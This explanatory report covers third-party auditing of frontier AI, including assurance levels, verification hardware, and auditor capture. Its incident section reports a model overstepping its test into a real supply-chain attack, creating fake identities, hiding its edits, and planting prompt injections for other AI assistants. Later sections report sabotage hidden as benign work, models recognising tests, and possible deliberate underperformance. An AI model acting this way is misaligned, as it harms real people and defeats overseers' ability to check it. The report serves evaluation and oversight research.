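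AI auditors could borrow protections from other industries. When two companies consider a merger, a "clean team" reads the confidential files and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, use monitored computers and divide the work so that few of them see everything. The developer must not see the auditors' tests either, because it could train the model to pass them. If the developer withholds information without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

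Even with these protections, a few people still learn the secrets. A company and its own government can probably accept that, since a court can punish an auditor who leaks. But a state can do little if a rival state's inspector takes the secrets home.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor needs to see more when the audit has to withstand more deception. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Black-box access only lets an auditor send the model requests and read its responses. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. The costs are the paper's own very rough estimates.

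| Level and confidence | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; computing records; staff interviews | Secret models; problems in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
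| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; any record or employee | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

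Brundage and colleagues rated the best assessments available in January 2026 as AAL-1. They expected auditors to be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of that year, and possibly for AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

An audit's level determines which disputes it could settle. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them, which may be reasonable when the company faces heavy penalties for lying. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They think AAL-4 may be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

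More access also protects against honest mistakes about what the auditor has examined. A company may have a well-controlled public product and a riskier internal version, so a correct finding about the product is weak evidence about the company. Even good filters on the public service can't prevent misuse of weights stolen from a poorly guarded server. The auditor should therefore specify the exact system, settings and safeguards that a finding covers.

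### What tests can and cannot establish

Testers who get a model to write working attack code have shown that it can, but if they fail, a more skilled team with more time might still succeed. An AAL-1 auditor can therefore say "we found no evidence of this ability in three weeks", but cannot say that the ability is absent.

A clean test result may prove little. If a model gives dangerous help in a fraction r of attempts, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)^n. If r is 3%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.97^100, or about 5%. A hundred failures in a row are therefore good evidence that the rate is below 3%, but it could easily be 1%. At a 1% rate, an attacker who also tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that the attacker's attempts resemble the testers', but a clever attacker will try different methods.

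Testers make the test as favourable to the model as they can by switching off its safeguards, giving it tools and letting it work for a long time. This produces a better estimate of the worst case, but it also makes the test itself more dangerous.

A finding can also become outdated, because a developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. For example, Anthropic added a new safety classifier to Fable 5 before restoring the model in July 2026, so earlier measurements of how often it refused harmless coding requests no longer applied.

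The remedy is to check each thing as often as it changes. Auditors could review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each new release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor the live service continuously. A certificate would list the conditions for its validity and lapse automatically if any of them failed. At AAL-2 and above, auditors would also confirm that customers are using the model they tested.

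### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

UK AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must find a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was then standard in its cyber tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

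In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by inserting malicious code into a real open-source project that the target might use (a supply-chain attack). It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants (prompt injection). The maintainer rejected the code. On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm.

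UK AISI, the evaluator, had allowed the internet access and had no system for watching the test as it ran. Some of its instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, although the model misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. Anthropic, the developer, had trained a model that deceived strangers to finish a task. Each could have blamed the other, but both published an analysis on 23 October.

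The two accounts agree on the main facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, that UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the cyber safeguards were off. Both sides found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated, and that it was the most aggressive of the models they compared. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted several models from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

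*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI tested that bias. In a long task, a model periodically works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools to prevent damage, or asked it about the attack. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with 16 edits, it kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

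The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for Claude that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

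The agreement between the accounts is some evidence that they are accurate, because each publisher admitted facts that reflected badly on it. It is weaker evidence than agreement between investigators who had worked separately, since the two groups shared transcripts and discussed their findings throughout. Their arrangement is still a useful model of tiered access. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. UK AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

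Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Anthropic had found that in an earlier incident of its own, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's false reasoning made the conduct look permitted. Both statements may be true, since they concern different incidents, but an outsider would need access to the monitoring systems to check.

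### Models that recognise a test

The larger disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), is over whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. UK AISI's evidence comes from 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack an outsider to reach its goal. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave for stopping in the other runs.

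| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

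Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier. The Opus 5.5 score is also hard to interpret because Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often that someone was testing whether they respect the limits their operators set. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or only better at recognising the test.

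Awareness can also make a model behave worse, since a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool outputs were fake, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do on the real internet. A classifier should publish awareness rates next to its results and repeat the test in settings that differ in realism. If the rate of bad behaviour varies with awareness, a score from one setting is a poor basis for a label.

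Access to the model's reasoning helps, because its visible output may hide what it is doing. In a separate test, UK AISI examined cases in which Mythos Preview, an earlier model, continued sabotage that was already under way. In 65% of these cases, the model reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as benign, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. But written reasoning comes from the model under investigation and may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

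For the October investigation, UK AISI could read the models' full reasoning and turn off their filters, which is roughly AAL-1 access. It lacked information about how the companies had trained the models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly. They could not test this, but someone with AAL-3 access to the training data could.

The amount of evidence is also a problem. When Anthropic searched its records for incidents like its own, a first scan left 9.2 million transcripts to review, and the company used Claude to read them. No team of human inspectors could read that many, so an outside classifier would also have to use AI, preferably a model from a different developer, and check a random sample by hand.

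### Technical substitutes for a human inspector

Engineers have proposed ways of checking a claim without letting any person see the secrets. The table compares four of them.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What both sides must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG (a verifier inside the chip's enclosure) | All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip | A signed statement about the chip's work, or a block on forbidden work | The factory, the enclosure, and whoever writes and updates the rule | A design in 2025 |
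| Confidential computing | One side's model and the other's tests, both encrypted | A test score | The chip's maker and the agreed test program | On sale, with small trials of joint evaluations |
| Cryptographic proof | The owner's secret data, which stay with the owner | A proof that a stated calculation is correct | The mathematics, and that the data are genuine and complete | Too costly for the largest models |
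| AI inspector | Both sides' secrets | One of a few answers agreed in advance | The model, its builder, its instructions and the machine it runs on | A proposal with simple demonstrations |

### A verifier inside the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that it is difficult to find an institution that all the major powers would trust as an inspector. So they propose adding a small second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

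The second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes. It uses a secret key to sign statements about the chip's work. The processors in a data centre combine their records into one broad statement, for example that a training run used less than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its key so it can no longer sign anything. It could also destroy the chip.

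Suppose two states agree to a limit of 10^26 operations per training run. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run at the limit takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If the devices confirm that 60 million went to permitted work, the remaining 48 million are too few for a forbidden run. But two such data centres would have 96 million unexplained chip-hours between them, which is enough if engineers can link the sites. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained hours across all sites and over time.

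Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe this kind of accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think even fairly small data centres may need monitoring, because advances in distributed training make it easier to split a run among them. Chips without the device would also be missed unless an inspector counted them in person or the two states tracked them from the factory.

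With FlexHEG, the parties must trust the people who build and update the device instead of an inspector. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design and let every party monitor the supply chain. The rule could come from the chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between. They also suggest that a chip should stop working if it misses a regular update, perhaps one every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down a rival's data centres by withholding one. If two rival states both had to sign, neither could change the rule alone, but each could still halt the other's chips by refusing to sign, unless the chips could keep running under the old rule.

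Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early ones might be less secure and handle only simple rules. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Resisting a well-funded intelligence agency that owns the building and can experiment on thousands of chips is much harder than resisting an ordinary thief.

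### Confidential computing and cryptographic proofs

Confidential computing is already on sale and suits a simpler task, in which a tester evaluates a developer's model without seeing it. A chip creates a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The developer sends in the encrypted model, the tester sends in encrypted questions, and the chip confirms that it is running only the program both have approved. The program releases only the score. The tester does not get the model, and the developer cannot train for the questions because it does not learn them.

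OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia chips, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials covered only small systems outside commercial use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. The two sides must also trust the chip's maker, and a Chinese official might reasonably hesitate to rely on an American company's word about what its chip is running. The developer could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses, but the verifier can prevent this by checking that the code and weights in the test match those in the live service.

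A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model, a short number that would change if anyone altered the weights. The developer could later prove that the model with this fingerprint scored below 20% on a test of dangerous capabilities, without revealing the weights. The verifier needs only the fingerprint, the statement and the proof.

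But generating such a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, so the method does not yet suit the largest models. The proof also covers only what the developer put in, so it can't reveal a second, secret model. Brundage and colleagues include cryptographic records of training in AAL-3 and AAL-4, neither of which was feasible when they wrote. They list unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography among the few things an AAL-4 audit could miss. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 make this a practical concern, and a verification scheme should be able to replace its cryptography quickly.

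### An AI model as the inspector

The methods above work best when someone can write the question as an exact calculation, but many classifications need judgment. In the Fable 5 dispute, the useful question was whether the jailbreak gave attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere. An inspector might need both Anthropic's test records and the government's intelligence about attackers to answer it.

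Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2025 that a capable AI model could act as the trusted third party for problems too large or complicated for cryptography. The two sides would first agree on the model, its instructions and the answers it may give, such as "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence". Each would then enter its secrets, and the model would compare them and release only one of those answers. The system would control where information can flow. It would also keep no memory afterwards, which would be an advantage over a human inspector, who cannot forget a secret on request.

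The proposal is at an early stage. Shumailov and colleagues showed that such a system could solve some simple, classic cryptography problems, which is far from judging a disputed frontier model. Scher and Thiergart also consider a mutually trusted AI evaluator and conclude that it would depend on favourable technological advances.

The company that trained the inspector might have given it a preference that tests do not reveal. Either side could also hide instructions in its own files to sway the verdict, much as Mythos 5 did when it tried to manipulate other AI assistants. The inspector might also reason badly on its own. Mythos 5's mistakes about the maintainer all favoured the same conclusion, and investigators found the pattern because they could read its answers. If the evidence and reasoning stay secret, nobody can catch such a pattern, and the losing side has nothing specific to appeal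 against.

Enough short answers can reveal a secret. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions can identify one value out of about a million. A government that could repeatedly ask whether a rival's training run exceeded different size thresholds would soon learn the size almost exactly. The two sides should therefore agree on the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

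The two sides could reduce the other dangers by using two inspector models, one from each side's preferred developer, and accepting a finding only when both agree. They could also test the inspectors beforehand on old cases with known answers, including some that contain planted instructions. The two models should be trained differently, or they may make the same mistakes.

### Measurable rules and intent

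A device can check a rule only if someone has turned it into a measurement, and the measurement may be a poor one. For example, a flexHEG system that flawlessly enforced a limit of 10^26 operations would have passed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Petrie and colleagues suggest using flexHEG to run ability tests during training and stop the run if a score is too high. But they acknowledge that a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests, and that this is very hard to detect while keeping the model private.

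Intent is even harder to verify. A record of computing work can show how large a training run was and roughly where the chips are, but not whether the owner wants the model for defence or attack. Devices can narrow the possibilities. For example, they could confirm that a model runs only in known civilian data centres, which would make secret military use harder. They cannot show what the owner plans to do after the agreement ends.

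Even complete transcripts may not be enough to determine intent. UK AISI had a record of every step of Mythos 5's attack and the accompanying reasoning, but Järviniemi and colleagues could show that the behaviour was dangerous much more firmly than they could explain what motivated it.

A classifier also needs human sources to judge people's intent. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well because they can test many kinds of claim and have a long record in other fields. An engineer might reveal a secret project that on-chip monitoring had not detected. Witnesses can lie, however, including ones planted by a government.

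## Capture by the companies being judged

Capture occurs when a body meant to be independent serves one of the parties it judges. A captured assessor can see all the evidence and still report it in the company's favour. Capture seldom requires a bribe, because a company can influence its assessor by choosing it, paying it, deciding what it sees, hiring its staff and supplying its ideas of what counts as a risk.

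In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which set out the classic theory of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because a state can give them things the market cannot, such as subsidies and protection from new competitors. They tend to get it because the gains go to a few companies while the costs are spread across many people. For example, a rule that moves $100 million from 100 million people to five companies is worth $20 million to each company but costs each person only a dollar.

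Ernesto Dal Bó's survey *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguishes a broad meaning of capture from a narrow one. The broad meaning, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), is "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", which includes ordinary lobbying. The narrow meaning covers only regulated companies manipulating the agency meant to control them, which is closer to the danger a third-party classifier faces. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, the danger of capture is greatest where technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three are true of AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption. An official who has to ask a company how its model works may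 come to see the risks as the company does.

### Choosing and paying the assessor

When companies pick their own assessors, a reputation for leniency wins business. The FRONTIER Act leaves this incentive in place because each very large developer would hire its own IVO.

The threat of losing its licence is more likely to keep an assessor honest if it has many clients. Suppose that every client is worth the same in future fees and drops any assessor that reports against it, and that an assessor caught in a false report loses its licence and all its clients. With n clients, an honest report against one of them loses the assessor that client for certain, while a false report puts all n at risk. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if the chance of being caught is above 1/n, which is 2% for an assessor with 50 clients and 50% for one with two. An assessor with a single client gains by lying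 unless it is certain to be caught. Only about five developers would need an IVO, so no IVO could have many of them as clients.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If one agency refused the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government certification, as IVOs would. Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that certification could not have restrained them, because an agency that refused to take part lost market share at once, while the penalties for bad ratings arrived about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

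*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies from 2011 that found signs of this bias in ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which a difference in method would not easily explain. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged bundled debts more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The size of the disagreement between the teams predicted later downgrades.

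So far, less depends on AI assessments than depended on ratings. If developers had to pass an assessment before releasing a model, a favourable finding would be worth far more to them, and the assessor would face more pressure.

Payment can also be indirect. In September 2026 Anthropic arranged for evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture to work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses under a separate arrangement, so an evaluator who found a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product that colleagues were promoting. The companies did not address this possible conflict in their press releases, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

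### Controlling access

An assessor that takes no fee from AI companies still depends on them for access to their models. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. METR disclosed that this arrangement encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported. Evaluators told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, that they have to be careful because they want the companies to give them access again, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

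A company can also weaken a test without falsifying anything, because testers with less time find fewer problems. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and tested less than it had planned. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

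*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines this dependence in 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes, looking at who designed each test and who controlled the computers, data, money and models behind it. Evaluators who designed a test without controlling those resources were at most partly independent. In a 2025 joint test, for example, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show that it ran any models. The study does not show that any evaluator changed a finding because of this dependence.

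Assessors also need access to a company's staff. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, which would limit what assessors can learn from them.

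### Shared staff and shared ideas

The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and many of the people in them know each other. METR rents space in a research centre that also houses staff from AI laboratories, and it has disclosed that some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with company employees. Assessors may also hope to work for a laboratory one day, which their organisation's financial accounts would not show.

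In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn of an ideological "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers share the same ideas about risk. They argue that developers already set much of the agenda. Bills and evaluations focus more on catastrophes caused by the model itself than on the everyday harm that a product might do in a school or a benefits office. Even an honest assessor could therefore miss the harms that most people encounter.

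This criticism is partly right, as the industry's draft severity scale for jailbreaks shows. But security officials and legislators also fear catastrophes, and a developer gains little from public attention to whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest, since two of them organise a project that tests AI in everyday use. A classifier could deal with the problem by having people outside both the industry and the evaluation profession help choose the list of harms.

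### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential for pollution to file a yearly audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits a year. The written rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

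Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for such audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a two-year reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
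- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old rules, so they could compare reported and measured pollution in both groups. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a kind of air pollution, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

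| | Old rules | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants in the reform than at the other plants, a difference that cannot be explained by better firms joining the reform.

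Plants in the reform also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

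### What the experiment can and cannot isolate

Every plant in the reform got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some parts would fail alone. If a central pool paid the auditor but the plant still chose who it was, the plant could shop for a lenient one. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to cover the measurements, and without back-checks, better-paid auditors could still take bribes.

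The evidence about accuracy pay, which began a year after the other parts of the reform, is weaker. Reported pollution at the plants in the reform had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

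The system would be hard to copy for AI because a back-check needs something to measure. Two engineers who sample the same chimney can expect similar results, but two teams testing a model may both miss a dangerous ability, and their agreement would then look like accuracy. Back-checks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a model gives the reported answers to a given set of prompts or whether a company's records match what the assessor wrote. Gujarat's regulator also had power over the plants. In the year before the study, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of those that filed audits. More honest reports would probably have changed less if plants had not expected the regulator to act on them.

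### Rewarding catches or rewarding vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to show how paying auditors a bounty for every violation they find can fail as a way to reward good work. In its model, an auditor decides whether to invest in good detection methods. AI companies see that decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. The government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones in advance. Careful auditing costs 1 unit more than careless auditing. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a careless one never does.

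Suppose the government offers auditors a payment of 1.2. With a bounty, it pays only when an auditor catches unsafe behaviour. With a "vigilant incentive", as Bova and colleagues call it, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it later finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives an auditor's average profit under each scheme.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Vigilant: careful auditor | Vigilant: careless auditor |
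|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The first row matters most. A careful auditor deters companies from violations, so it has none to report. It then earns no bounty, however large the bounty is, so it stops investing in careful audits and companies become unsafe again. The vigilant payment rewards deterrence, and it works as long as it exceeds the extra cost of careful auditing.

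The other rows show the weaknesses of the vigilant scheme. If companies are always safe, careless auditors earn more, so auditing standards fall until some company takes advantage. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, even a careful auditor usually loses the payment, because it must catch both companies in a race to keep it, and the probability of that is only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6).

The model rests on strong assumptions. Every company must use an auditor, and the government must be able to discover afterwards what an auditor missed. The main version has 50 auditors and 50 companies. Paying auditors helps less when there are only ten companies, and frontier AI has fewer than that. The model also has companies matched to auditors, so it explains why an auditor might become lazy but not why one might lie to please a client. Paying auditors too much can also cause overregulation, in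 which they slow down development that is worth its risks.

The FRONTIER Act is closer to the vigilant scheme than to a bounty, since an IVO can lose its licence over a model it wrongly cleared. Neither the Act nor Bova and colleagues' model penalises false alarms, though Bova and colleagues warn that a bounty would tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations. Gujarat's scheme avoided this temptation by paying auditors for correct readings, whether or not they showed a violation.

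### Separating the money from the judgment

In September 2026 Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed something like the Gujarat system for AI in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, help fund new ones, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could no longer shop for an auditor or withhold the next contract from one that displeased them. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Anthropic has also endorsed the idea of pooling the money.

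The plan's main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. If five companies contributed equally and one left after a bad report, the pool would lose a fifth of its income. Companies could therefore pressure the clearinghouse, instead of the auditor, by threatening to leave. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar problem. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

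Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. In the United States, public companies must already pay towards the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies' fees have helped fund the government's review of new medicines since 1992. Under their plan, one body would decide who qualifies as an IVO, and a separately governed administrator would assign the work. IVOs would bid with a written test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A company could object to an assessor over a documented conflict or lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay for each completed stage, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which could serve as back-checks.

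These plans deal with who chooses and pays the assessor, but the industry could still influence the standard the assessor applies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argue that no money from AI companies should go into defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would instead pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use. But if all evaluators use the same industry-funded tests, passing those tests can become what "tested" means, whatever the written standard requires. People from outside the industry should therefore decide which tests go into the shared set.

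Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also question how far a well-balanced board can protect a body like FINRA from capture. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but critics worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest. For example, a professor with no ties to the industry might join an AI body's board and two years later be running a laboratory that depends on computing power donated by a developer. The professor would still count as a public member, so the board would still comply with a rule on the number of public seats. Members should therefore have to declare their interests every year and leave if they acquire a serious conflict.

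Neutral funding is also scarce. Government funding brings political control, and donors may have ties to the industry. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote independent audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some from employees of leading AI companies (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). Brundage says these donors want more accountability, and he may well be right, but a rival government would have no way to check.

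### The case for industry money and industry experience

Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Good testing is also expensive. One outside tester wanted to check whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws, and would have had to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Companies can pay that immediately, while a public body may have to wait for its next budget.

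Strict rules on past employment would make the shortage worse. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) think a ban on everyone with past connections to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable. Milder measures also have drawbacks. Rotating evaluators between companies means each newcomer has to learn unfamiliar systems, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a developer makes recruitment harder.

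A company may also cooperate more with an assessor it has chosen. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. This is a good reason to let companies hire their own advisers, but a rival or a government needs a finding that the company did not arrange. The same firm should not both advise a company and judge it. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients.

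Stigler's theory also implies that established assessors have a reason to ask for demanding licensing rules, because new firms cannot afford to meet them. Once only a few large firms are left, the government may hesitate to punish any of them. Scholl argues that this has already happened in accounting, where officials have avoided destroying large firms for fear of leaving too few. Such hesitation would make the threat to revoke a licence much less credible, and both the FRONTIER Act and the vigilant incentive depend on that threat.

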